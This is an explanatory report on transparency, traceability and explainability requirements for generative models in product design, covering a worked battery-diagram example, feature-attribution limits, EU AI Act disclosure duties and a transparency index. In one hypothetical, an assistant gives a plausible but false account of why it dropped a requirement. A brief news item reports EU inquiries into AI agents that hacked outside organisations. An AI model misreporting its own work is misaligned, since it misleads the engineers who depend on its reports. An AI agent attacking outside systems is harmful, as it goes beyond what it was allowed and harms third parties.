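# Transparency, traceability and explainability requirements for generative models in product design, and what they cost in capability

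## How generative models are used in product design

A generative model is trained to produce new text, images, geometry or code. The two most important kinds in product design are large language models, which write text and code, and diffusion models, which mostly make images. Companies use them to draft requirements, diagrams, concept pictures, 3D parts and software for new products. Some companies also build them into the products they sell, for instance as a car's voice assistant.

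Other people then depend on the output. A colleague builds on the diagram, a customer buys the product, a regulator decides whether it may go on sale, and after an accident a court may have to work out who was at fault. Any of them may ask how the model was made, where a given output came from and why it came out as it did. These demands are called transparency, traceability and explainability. Meeting them takes money and time, and some ways of doing so may leave a firm with a less capable model.

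### What the models produce

Design projects usually start from requirements, which state what the product must do or must never do. Language models can draft requirements, tidy the wording and look for gaps. In *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, Breaux and Singhal (2026) argue that requirements are becoming more important because, as software agents make code easier to write, engineers put more of their effort into writing and checking requirements.

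Engineers use the requirements to draw diagrams of how a product's parts fit together and behave. They usually draw them in UML, a standard notation for software, or SysML, its counterpart for whole systems, including hardware. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs*, reviewed 34 studies in which language models generated or repaired such diagrams and stricter mathematical models. The language models generally handled the notation well but struggled with the meaning. Notation is still a problem in SysML v2, the newest version, though. According to *Automated Semantic Fault Localization in SysML v2* (2026), plain prompting often produces plausible text that fails the syntax check because the language model has mixed in the older version's grammar or made up keywords.

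The time savings look largest for concept images. In *How GM's designers use AI to accelerate their creative vision*, GM (2026) describes a designer who fed a few hand-drawn views of a Chevrolet concept into an AI tool and had a set of images and a short animation in less than a day. GM says this used to take several teams months. Yoon, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Component-Wise Sketching and Generation for Car Interior Design* that car exterior designers increasingly work this way. A studio can also fine-tune an image model by training it further on a small set of examples. Google's *From sketches to prototype* describes how Lovegrove Studio did this to capture its founder's style, in a project that aimed to produce a physical chair.

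A picture of a chair, however, does not specify its dimensions. *Exploring the Potentials and Challenges of Deep Generative Models in Product Design Conception* (Mueller and Mikelsons, 2024) lists the gap between images and usable 3D models as one of the main obstacles to using image generators in design. Other tools therefore generate the geometry itself. *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation* (De Curtò, Guillén and de Zarzà, 2026) tested seven language models on 97 simple parts: plates with holes, boxes, cylinders and L-shaped brackets. Each model filled in a structured form with dimensions and hole positions, and an ordinary program turned the form into a mesh, a surface made of small connected faces. After up to three rounds of correction, the best four models each got a mesh for 96 of the 97 parts. A mesh counted if the program built it without an error, even if it had the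 wrong dimensions or lacked a hole, so the study scored those separately.

A CAD script is a short program that builds a part step by step (draw a rectangle, extrude it, cut a hole), so an engineer can read the steps and change one. Researchers have trained language models to write such scripts for CadQuery, a Python library, as in *Towards High-Fidelity CAD Generation via LLM-Driven Program Generation* (2026). Commercial tools are also moving toward generating CAD from prompts. *Is Text-to-Code a Precursor to Text-to-CAD?* (Wong, 2026) shows a garden-hose thread that someone made in the CAD program Onshape by prompting a chatbot instead of writing the code by hand. Autodesk's *The next stage in 3D design is here* describes models that turn a text prompt into editable geometry and, for some tasks, also produce the sequence of CAD commands behind it. Autodesk's *Fusion Roadmap 2026* presents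 generating geometry from prompts as something the company is still working toward.

Language models also write simulation code. Pradas Gómez, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2025), in *A team of three*, cite a system in which several agents driven by language models solve mechanics problems by writing finite-element code, which divides a part into small pieces and computes the stress in each. They found such work to be the exception, since only 8 of the 40 engineering-design papers they assessed reached the later phases of design, where a rough concept becomes a part with exact dimensions. Most of what researchers know about generative models in design therefore concerns the early phases.

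The main attraction of generative models in product design is speed. *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* (2026) reports that work on automotive software was at least ten times faster with its approach than with traditional processes. At that pace, a firm produces design artefacts (requirements, drawings, code and anything else in a design that others rely on) faster than its engineers used to, and somebody still has to check them.

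### Design tool or part of the product

When a firm uses a model as a design tool, the model's output is a draft that engineers can inspect for as long as they like. The product that reaches the customer may contain no AI at all. The people who ask for explanations are mostly professionals: the engineer who has to build on the draft, the reviewer who signs it off, the safety assessor, and perhaps a manufacturer buying the component. Regulators and courts usually get involved later and ask about the finished design.

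A model shipped inside a product keeps generating output after the sale. Suppose a bicycle maker puts a language model in its phone app to answer riders' questions about the battery. Each answer is new, and no engineer reads it before the rider acts on it. The rider and the technician who gets the bicycle back both want explanations, and a regulator may want to know how the maker tested the model before release. When the firm uses a model as a design tool, it is the supplier's customer and can demand answers, but when it ships a model, it must answer questions from others, often about a model that a different company built.

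### How the models generate

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a number. Software splits the prompt into tokens and feeds them through a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations. Training sets the network's weights, billions of numbers that stay the same for every prompt. The network also computes new intermediate numbers, called activations, for each prompt.

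At the end of the calculation every token in the model's vocabulary has a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is a setting called the temperature. The software then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities. It appends that token to the text and runs the network again for the next one. Suppose only two tokens can follow "stop charging above", "45" with a score of 2 and "60" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1 the model writes "45" about 73% of the time, and at 0.2 more than 99% of the time. Engineers who want repeatable output set the temperature low, and de Curtò and colleagues used 0.15 for their parts.

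Many current models write intermediate reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They generate it as tokens, in the same way as the rest of their output.

In *Evaluating the Current Role of Generative AI in Engineering Development and Design*, Kretzschmar, Dammann and colleagues (2024) outline how diffusion models generate images. During training, software adds noise to real images step by step until almost nothing of the picture is left, and a network learns to predict that noise. To make a new image, the software starts with a whole image of random noise and the network removes a little at a time, usually guided at each step by a text prompt or a sketch. This process produces no written reasoning that an engineer could read.

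Neither kind of model has access to a firm's internal documents unless somebody supplies them. The common method is retrieval, in which a search program looks through the firm's standards and old specifications and pastes the passages that seem relevant into the prompt before it goes to the model. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the output now depends on what the search found, so anyone who wants to trace it needs to know which passages were supplied.

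### Access through an interface and access to the weights

Most firms rent generative models hosted by a provider, sending prompts over the internet and getting text or images back. An engineer can store the prompts and answers, rephrase a question, ask the model to explain itself and test the output. The provider decides whether the engineer sees token probabilities, whether the chain of thought appears in full or as a summary, and how long the current version stays available. Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*, describe rewriting the prompt as arguably the most accessible way for users of hosted models to reduce errors.

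A firm that holds a model's weights can also run the model on its own machines, keep one version unchanged for as long as the product is on the market, read the activations while the model works, and retrain it. Methods that explain an output from a model's internal workings need this access, so a firm with only an interface cannot use them. Some arrangements fall between these two. Newcomb and Ochoa describe a tool for drawing business processes whose makers fine-tuned GPT-4o, which OpenAI lets outsiders adapt through its service without seeing the weights.

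How a firm accesses a model can matter more than which model it chooses. The seven models in the CAD study all have downloadable weights, but the researchers used them through a hosting company's interface and so worked under the same limits as with a closed model. Even a firm that downloads the weights seldom gets the training data, so it usually cannot search that data for the examples an output might depend on.

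### How engineers account for a decision

Engineers had ways to explain their design choices long before language models. They number every requirement and keep a traceability matrix, a table in which each row lists a requirement, the part of the design that meets it and the test that checks it. An empty cell means someone overlooked a part or a test. Engineers can also use the matrix to look up why a part exists. If no row lists the part, either it is unnecessary or nobody wrote down the requirement it meets.

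Firms keep the matrix accurate in two other ways. They store drawings, models and specifications in a product record that holds every version, with the names of whoever changed it and whoever approved the change. They also run verification tests, which compare the finished product with the requirement. For example, a tester puts the battery in a heated chamber, connects the charger and checks whether the current stops.

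This kind of record-keeping relies on a person having made each decision. If the record does not explain an odd choice, a colleague can look up who made it and ask why. When a model drafted the design, the record leads to the engineer who ran the model, and that engineer may not know the reason for the choice.

### A missing cut-off

In an invented example, a firm that makes electric bicycles has written 40 requirements for a new battery. Requirement 17 is to stop charging when the cells are hotter than 45 °C, because charging a hot lithium-ion battery ages it and can start a fire. An engineer gives the list to an assistant built on a large language model and asks for a state diagram, which shows the conditions the battery can be in and the events that move it from one to another. The assistant returns a diagram with the states Idle, Charging, Full and Fault. In it, charging ends when the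 cells are full or the rider pulls the plug, but not when the cells are too hot.

The diagram follows the rules of the notation, so a syntax checker accepts it, but a programmer who works from it will write software that keeps charging a hot battery.

In a state diagram, a temperature limit is typically a guard, a condition that must hold before the system may change state. In *Structure- and Event-Driven Frameworks for State Machine Modeling with Large Language Models*, Abdulkarim, Boyd and colleagues (2026) gave two language models plain-English descriptions of eight systems, including a dishwasher and a bread maker. They compared the results by hand with experts' diagrams, using the F1 score, which is 1 when the model finds every element and invents none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.90 for states and 0.75 for transitions. GPT-4o scored 0.23 for guards and 0.00 for the actions that accompany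 a transition. Both models date from 2024, and the marking was strict, since a correct guard on a wrong transition counted as wrong. Newer models probably do better, but these models drew states far more reliably than guards, and safety limits tend to be guards. *Generating Software Architecture Description from Source Code* (2025) reports a similar weakness in state diagrams that GPT-4o drew from program code, where transitions were labelled "timeout" with no duration.

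The traceability matrix would expose the gap, provided that somebody filled it in with care:

| Requirement | Where the diagram meets it | Verification test |
|---|---|---|
| 16. Charging stops when the cells are full | Charging → Full | Charge to full, measure current |
| 17. Charging stops above 45 °C | (none) | Heat to 46 °C, measure current |
| 18. Unplugging ends charging | Charging → Idle | Unplug, read state |

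If the engineer also had the assistant fill in the matrix, row 17 might point to the Fault state and look complete. Even a correct matrix shows only that the cut-off is missing, which leaves the firm with three questions.

The firm would like to know how the model was built, including whether its supplier ever tested it on state diagrams and whether it is known to drop guards.

It is unclear what input produced this diagram. The model may have received all 40 requirements, or the software may have cut the list short. Retrieval may have added the specification of an older battery that had no temperature limit.

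The cut-off may be missing for one of two reasons, both suggested by Rahmanian and colleagues' study of class diagrams, which show a system's components but not its behaviour. They compared 60 chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 with the diagrams that followed. In some cases, something the requirements demanded was missing from the reasoning, an error they call a Missed Requirement. In others, an element planned in the reasoning was left out of the diagram, which they call a Dropped Step. Mismatches between reasoning and diagram, including unplanned additions, made up 48% of all errors, and mismatches between requirements and reasoning made up 31%. In a smaller sample from the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mismatches between requirements and reasoning were the more common of the two.

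If the model never considered requirement 17, a stricter prompt might help. In a trial on 13 design problems, such prompts raised the average F1 score by 4 percentage points. If the model planned the cut-off but didn't draw it, comparing its reasoning with the finished diagram could reveal the omission, but in the same trial this check did not consistently improve results.

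## What the three requirements mean and how to test them

The bicycle firm's three questions about its missing cut-off correspond to the three requirements. Model transparency means that a developer discloses how it built, tested and released a model, and which limits it knows of. The firm could use this information to find out whether anyone had tested the assistant on state diagrams. Output traceability is the ability to trace an output back to the process, inputs, sources or training data behind it. This would let the firm determine whether requirement 17 ever reached the model. A system is explainable when someone or something can enable a particular person to understand a particular aspect of it in a particular context. Here, the firm wants to understand why the cut-off is missing.

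Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand a model's internal workings. It differs from explainability, although many writers use the two words as synonyms. If the engineer discovers that the software cut the list short after requirement 16, that fully explains the omission without anyone looking inside the neural network. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats interpretability as a passive characteristic of a model and explainability as an active one, meaning steps the model takes to clarify its workings. This distinction doesn't cover the engineer's case, where the explanation came from a log.

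### How NIST and ISO use the words

A customer or regulator may use the same words differently. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from the AI risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST, uses transparency for "what happened", explainability for "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability for "why" it did and what the decision means to the user. An explanation in this sense describes a mechanism, so the question "Why is the cut-off missing?" falls under interpretability, although most engineers would call it a request for an explanation.

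NIST's definition of transparency is also broad, ranging from design decisions and training data to who decided to deploy the system. It includes much of output traceability, since NIST lists tracing decisions to subsets of the training data as one way to support transparency. In an earlier draft taxonomy, NIST (2021) tied transparency to whether the output is sufficient to evaluate compliance, and interpretability to whether people can use the output to make a meaningful decision. NIST is now revising the 2023 framework too.

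The international bodies ISO and IEC start from what stakeholders want to know. ISO (2025) describes its technical specification on explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254, as a set of methods for meeting stakeholders' objectives about the "behaviours, outputs and results" of AI systems. This is broader than explaining a system's mechanism and seems to cover much of what NIST calls interpretability. Transparency has its own standard, which ISO (2025) describes as a taxonomy of information elements, each linked to the objectives of different stakeholders.

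People also disagree about how much the disclosed information has to achieve. An AI Standards Hub workshop, held to inform the ISO/IEC work, proposed that transparency requires "meaningful, faithful, comprehensive, accessible and understandable information", but noted that disclosure alone may be enough under other definitions. The technology trade association ITI (2022) includes explainability, interpretability and disclosure under transparency. A firm that writes "transparent" into a supply contract should therefore specify which questions the supplier has to answer.

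### Explainable to whom, and about what

Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) give the most useful definition of explainability for engineers in *Exploring Explainability*. They reviewed 229 papers, then settled the wording in a workshop with philosophers and psychologists. Under their definition, a system is explainable with respect to a given aspect, for a given addressee and context, exactly when some explainer can give the addressee information that enables them to understand that aspect in that context. The aspect may be the system's reasoning, its internals, a single decision, its accuracy or what it knows about the user. The context includes the task, the time pressure and the stakes.

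The explainer can be anyone or anything. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) compared four such definitions in *In Terms of Explainability* and proposed separating the explaining system from the explained one, so that a logging program can explain a language model. They call a system self-explainable only when it explains itself.

Shah, Hussein and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement*, applied the definition to AI tools that turn requirements into diagrams, and interviewed ten requirements engineers from regulated industries. An engineer in medical devices described something very close to the battery example: the requirements clearly stated that the system should pause, and the tool left the pause out with no explanation. An engineer in car manufacturing had to show that each diagram complied with rules such as ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for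 road vehicles, and so the team checked every one by hand. These two people need to understand different things about similar tools, as the engineer and the safety assessor do in the battery example:

| Slot | Engineer | Safety assessor |
|---|---|---|
| System S | The diagram assistant | The diagram assistant |
| Aspect X | Why this diagram has no 45 °C cut-off | Which kinds of requirement the assistant tends to drop |
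| Addressee A | Knows batteries and state diagrams, but not neural networks | Knows hazards and standards, has never used the assistant |
| Context C | Design review, an hour to spare, assistant still available | Audit a year later, perhaps after the provider has withdrawn the model |
| Explainer E | The assistant, or software that compares its input with its output | The firm's safety engineer |
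| Information I | The prompt as the model received it, the retrieved passages, reruns with changes | Error rates for each kind of diagram element, stored prompts and diagrams |
| Sign of understanding | Changes the input and gets the cut-off back | Picks out the diagrams that need a check by hand |

The last row follows from the definition but is not part of it. Chazette and colleagues tie explainability to understanding partly because researchers already know how to measure understanding, for instance with questionnaires and usability tests.

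An explanation that fills the engineer's column is of little use to the assessor, who learns why one diagram went wrong but nothing about the next 200. The assessor's background also differs from the engineer's, and *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) makes explanation depend on domain knowledge. If the assessor asks about the battery instead of the assistant, S changes. The firm can then explain the charging software using the corrected diagram and the heat test, without explaining the language model.

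When the model is part of the product, there is no finished design to explain in place of the model's answer. A rider who asks the bicycle app whether a warm battery is safe to charge has a few seconds to judge the answer and cannot see the prompt.

### Four hard cases

Publishing only a model's weights provides poor model transparency, because the weights don't describe the training data or the tests the model failed. By the standards workshop's definition, this is hardly transparency at all, because almost nobody can understand billions of numbers. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* uses a stricter definition, under which a model is transparent only if it is understandable by itself. The weights are still useful for rerunning the prompt on an unchanged model.

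A complete log of how the assistant made the diagram, called a generation record, holds the prompt, the retrieved passages, the model version and the settings. The engineer can use it to trace the diagram back to everything that went in and still not know why the cut-off is missing. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) compares this kind of situation to watching an object fall from a table. People can see it fall, but how well they understand the event depends on how much physics they know.

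Suppose the assistant answers the engineer's question itself, writing that it left out the cut-off because temperature protection belongs in the battery's hardware. Many batteries do have a protection circuit, so the engineer accepts this. In fact, the search program had pasted in the specification of an older battery with no temperature limit, and the model had copied that. Under Chazette and colleagues' definition, the engineer has arguably not understood the omission, because their belief about it is false. A questionnaire that measured only whether engineers found the explanation clear would miss this problem.

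Leue and colleagues want to close this gap with a definition that requires an explanation to be provably correct and to measurably help the reader. By correct they mean that the explanation follows from provably correct models of the system and its context. This may be realistic for a traffic controller, their case study. But nobody has a readable, provably correct model of why a large language model writes what it writes, so explanations of generative models have to be tested by experiment rather than proved correct.

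The full calculation behind the diagram would be a correct explanation, but it is far too long for a person to read. A language model with 70 billion weights performs roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations for each token, which would take more than 4,000 years to read at one operation per second. *Interpretability is not Explainability* (2023) gives a strict standard called simulatability, which requires that a person be able to contemplate the entire model at once, and no large language model comes near meeting it. Every readable explanation of a large language model leaves out almost all of the calculation, so somebody has to check that the missing part did not matter.

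### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation reports what produced the output. A plausible explanation convinces its reader, whether or not it is faithful. The story about the battery's hardware was plausible but not faithful, while listing the 140 billion operations would be faithful but would not convince anyone.

In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) propose systems that help professionals answer "Why does this make sense?" and leave "How did the algorithm decide?" to people who validate models. Where appropriate, these systems would put plausibility in context ahead of exhaustive detail about the algorithm. The researchers also ask how to keep such explanations faithful. In a design tool, this approach would help with one of the engineer's tasks, judging whether a design choice makes sense. A good argument for putting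 the cut-off in hardware is useful whatever its origin, because the engineer can check it against the hardware. But it doesn't help the engineer find out why the assistant dropped requirement 17 or what it will drop next.

An engineer can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing or removing the factor it cites and running the prompt again. Suppose the explanation is that the old battery's specification caused the model to omit the cut-off. The engineer can write a 45 °C limit into that specification, or delete the specification from the prompt. One run proves little because the model samples its tokens. If the cut-off is missing in 18 of 20 runs with the old specification and in 17 of 20 without it, the explanation is almost certainly wrong. If it is missing in only 3 of the 20 runs without the specification, the explanation has strong support.

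These tests can mislead in two ways. Deleting a passage also shortens the prompt, which may itself affect the result, so a careful tester replaces the passage with an unrelated one of the same length. The result may also have two causes, each sufficient alone. If the software cut requirement 17 from the list and the old specification had no limit either, repairing only one might change nothing, although both matter, so the tester has to repair them together.

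Another test is to give a reader the explanation and some new inputs, and ask what the system will do. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* likens such checks of understanding to school exams. The test needs a comparison group that has not seen the explanation, because an experienced battery engineer might guess well without it. The choice of new inputs matters even more. Suppose the assistant tends to drop every kind of guard, but a false explanation attributes this to the word "temperature". Readers given either the true or the false explanation would predict that the assistant will drop another temperature limit. Their predictions would differ only for a case such as a voltage limit.

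All three tests also apply to a model's chain of thought, read as an explanation of its answer.

### What feature attribution cannot show

Many explanation tools compute a score for each input instead of running a change-the-factor test. This is feature attribution, a post-hoc method, meaning it explains a model after training. A "feature" here is an input such as a temperature or a pixel, not a pattern inside the network. Meske and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends a medication dose and displays age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08 and kidney function +0.15. These scores do not establish that a higher age would raise the output, or that an input with a score of zero would make no difference.

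Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this reading is unsafe for two of the most common methods. SHAP averages how much the output changes when one input joins various combinations of the others. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one. Both methods compare the actual input x with a baseline, which may be the training data or a single reference such as an all-black image. Both are also complete, meaning that the scores φ(j) add up to the gap between the model's output and its average output on the baseline:

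Σ φ(j) = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

The other property they share is linearity. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score its own function would give it alone.

The problem appears even with one input. Suppose a small neural network inside the battery sets the charging current from the cell temperature. The cells are at 44 °C and the baseline is 20 °C, so completeness requires temperature's score to equal the current at 44 °C minus the current at 20 °C. Network A sets the current to 5 amperes at every temperature. Network B raises it steadily from 5 amperes at 20 °C to 6 at 43 °C, then lowers it by 1 ampere per degree. Both networks supply 5 amperes at 20 °C and at 44 °C, so temperature scores zero in both. Yet warming the cells by one more degree would cut network B's current by a fifth and leave network A's unchanged.

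The general proof works in much the same way. For any behaviour near x and any score, there is a model with that behaviour and that score, because one can bend the function away from x until the sum comes out right. Linearity lets the proof do this for one input among many. Someone who sees only the scores therefore cannot distinguish two models that differ in exactly the respect in question. Call a test's sensitivity the chance that it detects an effect that exists, and its specificity the chance that it reports none when there is none, both for the worst-case model. Then any test based on the scores alone obeys

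sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

and a coin flip already reaches 1.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around x, with part of the baseline outside the range the user asks about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave as specified near x and consist of straight pieces elsewhere, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size. Bilodeau and colleagues add that the proof would carry over to discrete inputs with more than a few values. Requirement 17 can only be present in the prompt or absent from it, so the theorem does not cover that case. The theorem is also a worst-case result, and the model a firm actually uses may behave better.

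Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice, not only in the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the scores had predicted how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near x did much better on some of the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. These were small predictive networks, so the numbers do not transfer directly to a language model that draws diagrams, but they are a good reason to distrust a heat map over a prompt until somebody has changed the highlighted words and rerun the prompt.

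Some things remain possible. If the model is linear, the usual methods recover its behaviour exactly, and for very small changes the plain slope is reliable. For everything else, Bilodeau and colleagues fall back on running the model many times. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate L, then n random trials within a range δ detect an effect of size ε with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

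and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, a 5% change in the input and a 1% change in the output, five trials on one input give about 92%. For ten inputs that may act together, they put the figure at roughly 20,000 trials for over 90%, because the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

An engineer can run such trials on a hosted model because they don't require access to the weights. They are practical for checking a few suspected causes, such as an old specification and a truncated list, but infeasible for testing every combination of words in a long prompt.

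### Writing a requirement that can fail

"The tool shall be explainable" is useless as a requirement, because no test could show that the tool had failed it. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) developed a guideline for writing better explainability requirements in *From Quality Properties to Practice*. They screened 70 papers and kept eight, interviewed three developers, and had 20 practitioners rate 21 properties of a good requirement and pick the five most important. The guideline has ten properties: unambiguity, clarity, understandability, verifiability, readability, structuredness, singularity, objectivity, terminological clarity and completeness.

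Each property comes with a writing instruction. A complete requirement states the actor, the trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected outcome. A singular requirement covers one aspect, and a verifiable one has measurable criteria. Correctness was among the practitioners' top choices, but Obaidi and colleagues left it out because nobody can judge from the wording alone whether a requirement fits the real need. A requirement can therefore satisfy all ten properties and still specify the wrong explanation.

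The evidence for the guideline is thin. Six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand with the guideline, then three more with a tool that built the guideline into prompts for GPT-4o-mini. The average time fell from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds, but everyone worked by hand first, so some of the gain may come from practice. Eighteen developers then rated the quality of both sets, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the two. Both sets used the guideline, so the study does not show that the guideline improves on writing without one.

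One of the tool's worst-rated requirements was for explanations "to make the user interface of the mathematics app easier to understand". It did not specify which parts were hard to understand, when the explanations should appear or how a tester could tell whether they had worked.

The bicycle firm could start by filling in the slots: "During design review, the assistant shall explain to the engineer why a state diagram omits a requirement." This is better, but any fluent answer would pass. The firm needs one criterion for faithfulness and another for understanding, and the singularity rule puts them in separate requirements:

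Under R1, when an engineer asks during design review why a state diagram omits a requirement, the assistant shall name the passage in its input that caused the omission. To test this, testers prepare 50 prompts, each with one misleading passage. The assistant omits the requirement in at least 8 of 10 runs with the passage and in at most 2 of 10 without it. It passes if it names the right passage for at least 45 of the 50 prompts. Under R2, the assistant's explanations shall enable engineers to predict further omissions. Twenty engineers see earlier diagrams with the explanations, and twenty others see the same diagrams without them. Both groups then predict, for ten new prompts, whether the diagram will omit a given requirement. The assistant passes if the first group's accuracy is at least 20 percentage points higher.

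The thresholds are invented, and a real firm would set them according to how much harm a wrong explanation could do. At these thresholds, an assistant that identifies the right passage only 80% of the time would pass R1 about once in twenty attempts. The testers should also include omissions that no passage caused, because otherwise an assistant that always attributes the omission to the retrieved document might score well.

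Under R1, the assistant must identify a cause rather than a remedy. If it only had to name a change that brings the cut-off back, it could suggest adding "draw the cut-off" to the prompt, which would work nearly every time but wouldn't explain why the cut-off was missing.

Neither requirement gives the assessor the error rates they need for guards, states and transitions on diagrams like the firm's own. For the language model in the bicycle app, the firm would have to run R2 with riders instead of engineers, and repeat it whenever the provider changed the model.

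## Disclosing how a model was built

A firm that wants to know how a developer built a model usually starts with the model card, in which the developer describes what the model is for, how it scored in tests and where it tends to fail. A system card covers the whole product, including the filters and other safeguards around the model. Developers largely decide what goes into either card. The European Union now also requires a public summary of the training data and technical documentation that stays mostly confidential.

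### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act places these duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their own products. The duties began on 2 August 2025, although Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025) notes that models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

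According to *Recital 107* of the Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the public summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", partly to protect trade secrets. The official template calls for the size of the training data, the public and private datasets used, and, as the trade publication PYMNTS reports, the top 10% of scraped web domains. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future, which had proposed a stricter template, complains that the AI Office accepted broad ranges instead of the exact figures the group had wanted.

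Most of the detail on technical documentation is in a voluntary code of practice that providers can sign to show that they comply. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) sets out a Model Documentation Form with tick boxes for who may see each item. Downstream providers, the firms that build a model into their own AI systems, should receive their part without asking. The AI Office and national authorities have to request theirs, give a legal basis and ask only for what they strictly need.

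| Item on the form | Downstream providers | National authorities | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum input size | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hardware and software needed | Yes | No | No |
| Number of parameters (weights) | Range, such as 50 to 100 billion | Range | Two significant figures |
| Kinds of training data and how the provider cleaned them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
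| How the provider obtained and selected the data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of training data | No | One significant figure | Two significant figures |
| Training process and reasons for design choices | No | Yes | Yes |
| Computation used for training | No | Order of magnitude | Two significant figures |
| Energy used for training | No | Yes | Yes |

A downstream provider therefore learns roughly what the model is and how to connect it, but little about how it was trained. Many of the answers are also short. The form recommends 20 words for the model's architecture and 400 for the training process. It has no field for test scores or known weaknesses.

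A separate commitment partly fills that gap. Signatories must give downstream providers any further information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for their own system. They must normally do so within 14 days of a request, subject to trade secret protections. Signatories must also keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after releasing the model, so a safety assessor could still ask about a withdrawn model. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from these commitments if they meet certain conditions, unless the model is advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

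### The AI Office since August 2026

The approaching enforcement date seems to have led several large developers to publish summaries of their training data. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* had earlier found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. By 7 August 2026 all three had published at least one, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab found 39 summaries in total, only one of them from a Chinese company, and thought about 20 more were missing.

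The lab graded 38 of them, mostly C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. No provider named the websites it crawls, although the template asks for them. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not say which edition, so nobody can look up which pages the model may have learned from. Google used a single document for whole families of models, even where the models differed significantly.

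According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission had contacted developers that had not published a summary or had ignored its informal questions. It also asked some of the leading developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor use after release.

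Safety incidents then took up much of EU regulators' attention. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that in October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The same issue describes an open letter urging the EU to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The signatories also want the EU to be able to check what providers tell it, because the most demanding duties rest on the providers' own declarations. Such checks would need staff, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people.

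### State laws in the United States

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover where the data came from, whether the developer bought or licensed any of it, and whether it includes copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, argue that the law is hard to enforce because it names no agency to do so and prescribes no standard format. The state would probably have to sue under its general unfair competition law, which caps the penalty at $2,500 per violation. A private party would have to show that it lost money because of the missing disclosure itself, which is harder than showing that a developer used its work.

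Two other state laws cover the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to issue a report with each new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Both laws address dangers such as help with making weapons, so the reports they require need not mention engineering diagrams.

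### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

An index run from Stanford is the most systematic measure of what developers disclose about foundation models, which are much the same as general-purpose models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether the developer discloses the size of its training data, and gave one point for each indicator satisfied. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The mean fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40.

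Companies were most opaque about their training data, the computing power used for training, how people use their models and the economic effects of that use. Most companies published test results, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed train-test overlap, which is how much of a test's content was already in the training data. When there is overlap, a model can score well by reproducing answers from its training data.

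The fall of 17 points overstates how much disclosure declined. Four of the 13 companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) were new to the index and averaged about 22 points. Without them the 2025 mean would be about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. Five companies from 2024 had also dropped out.
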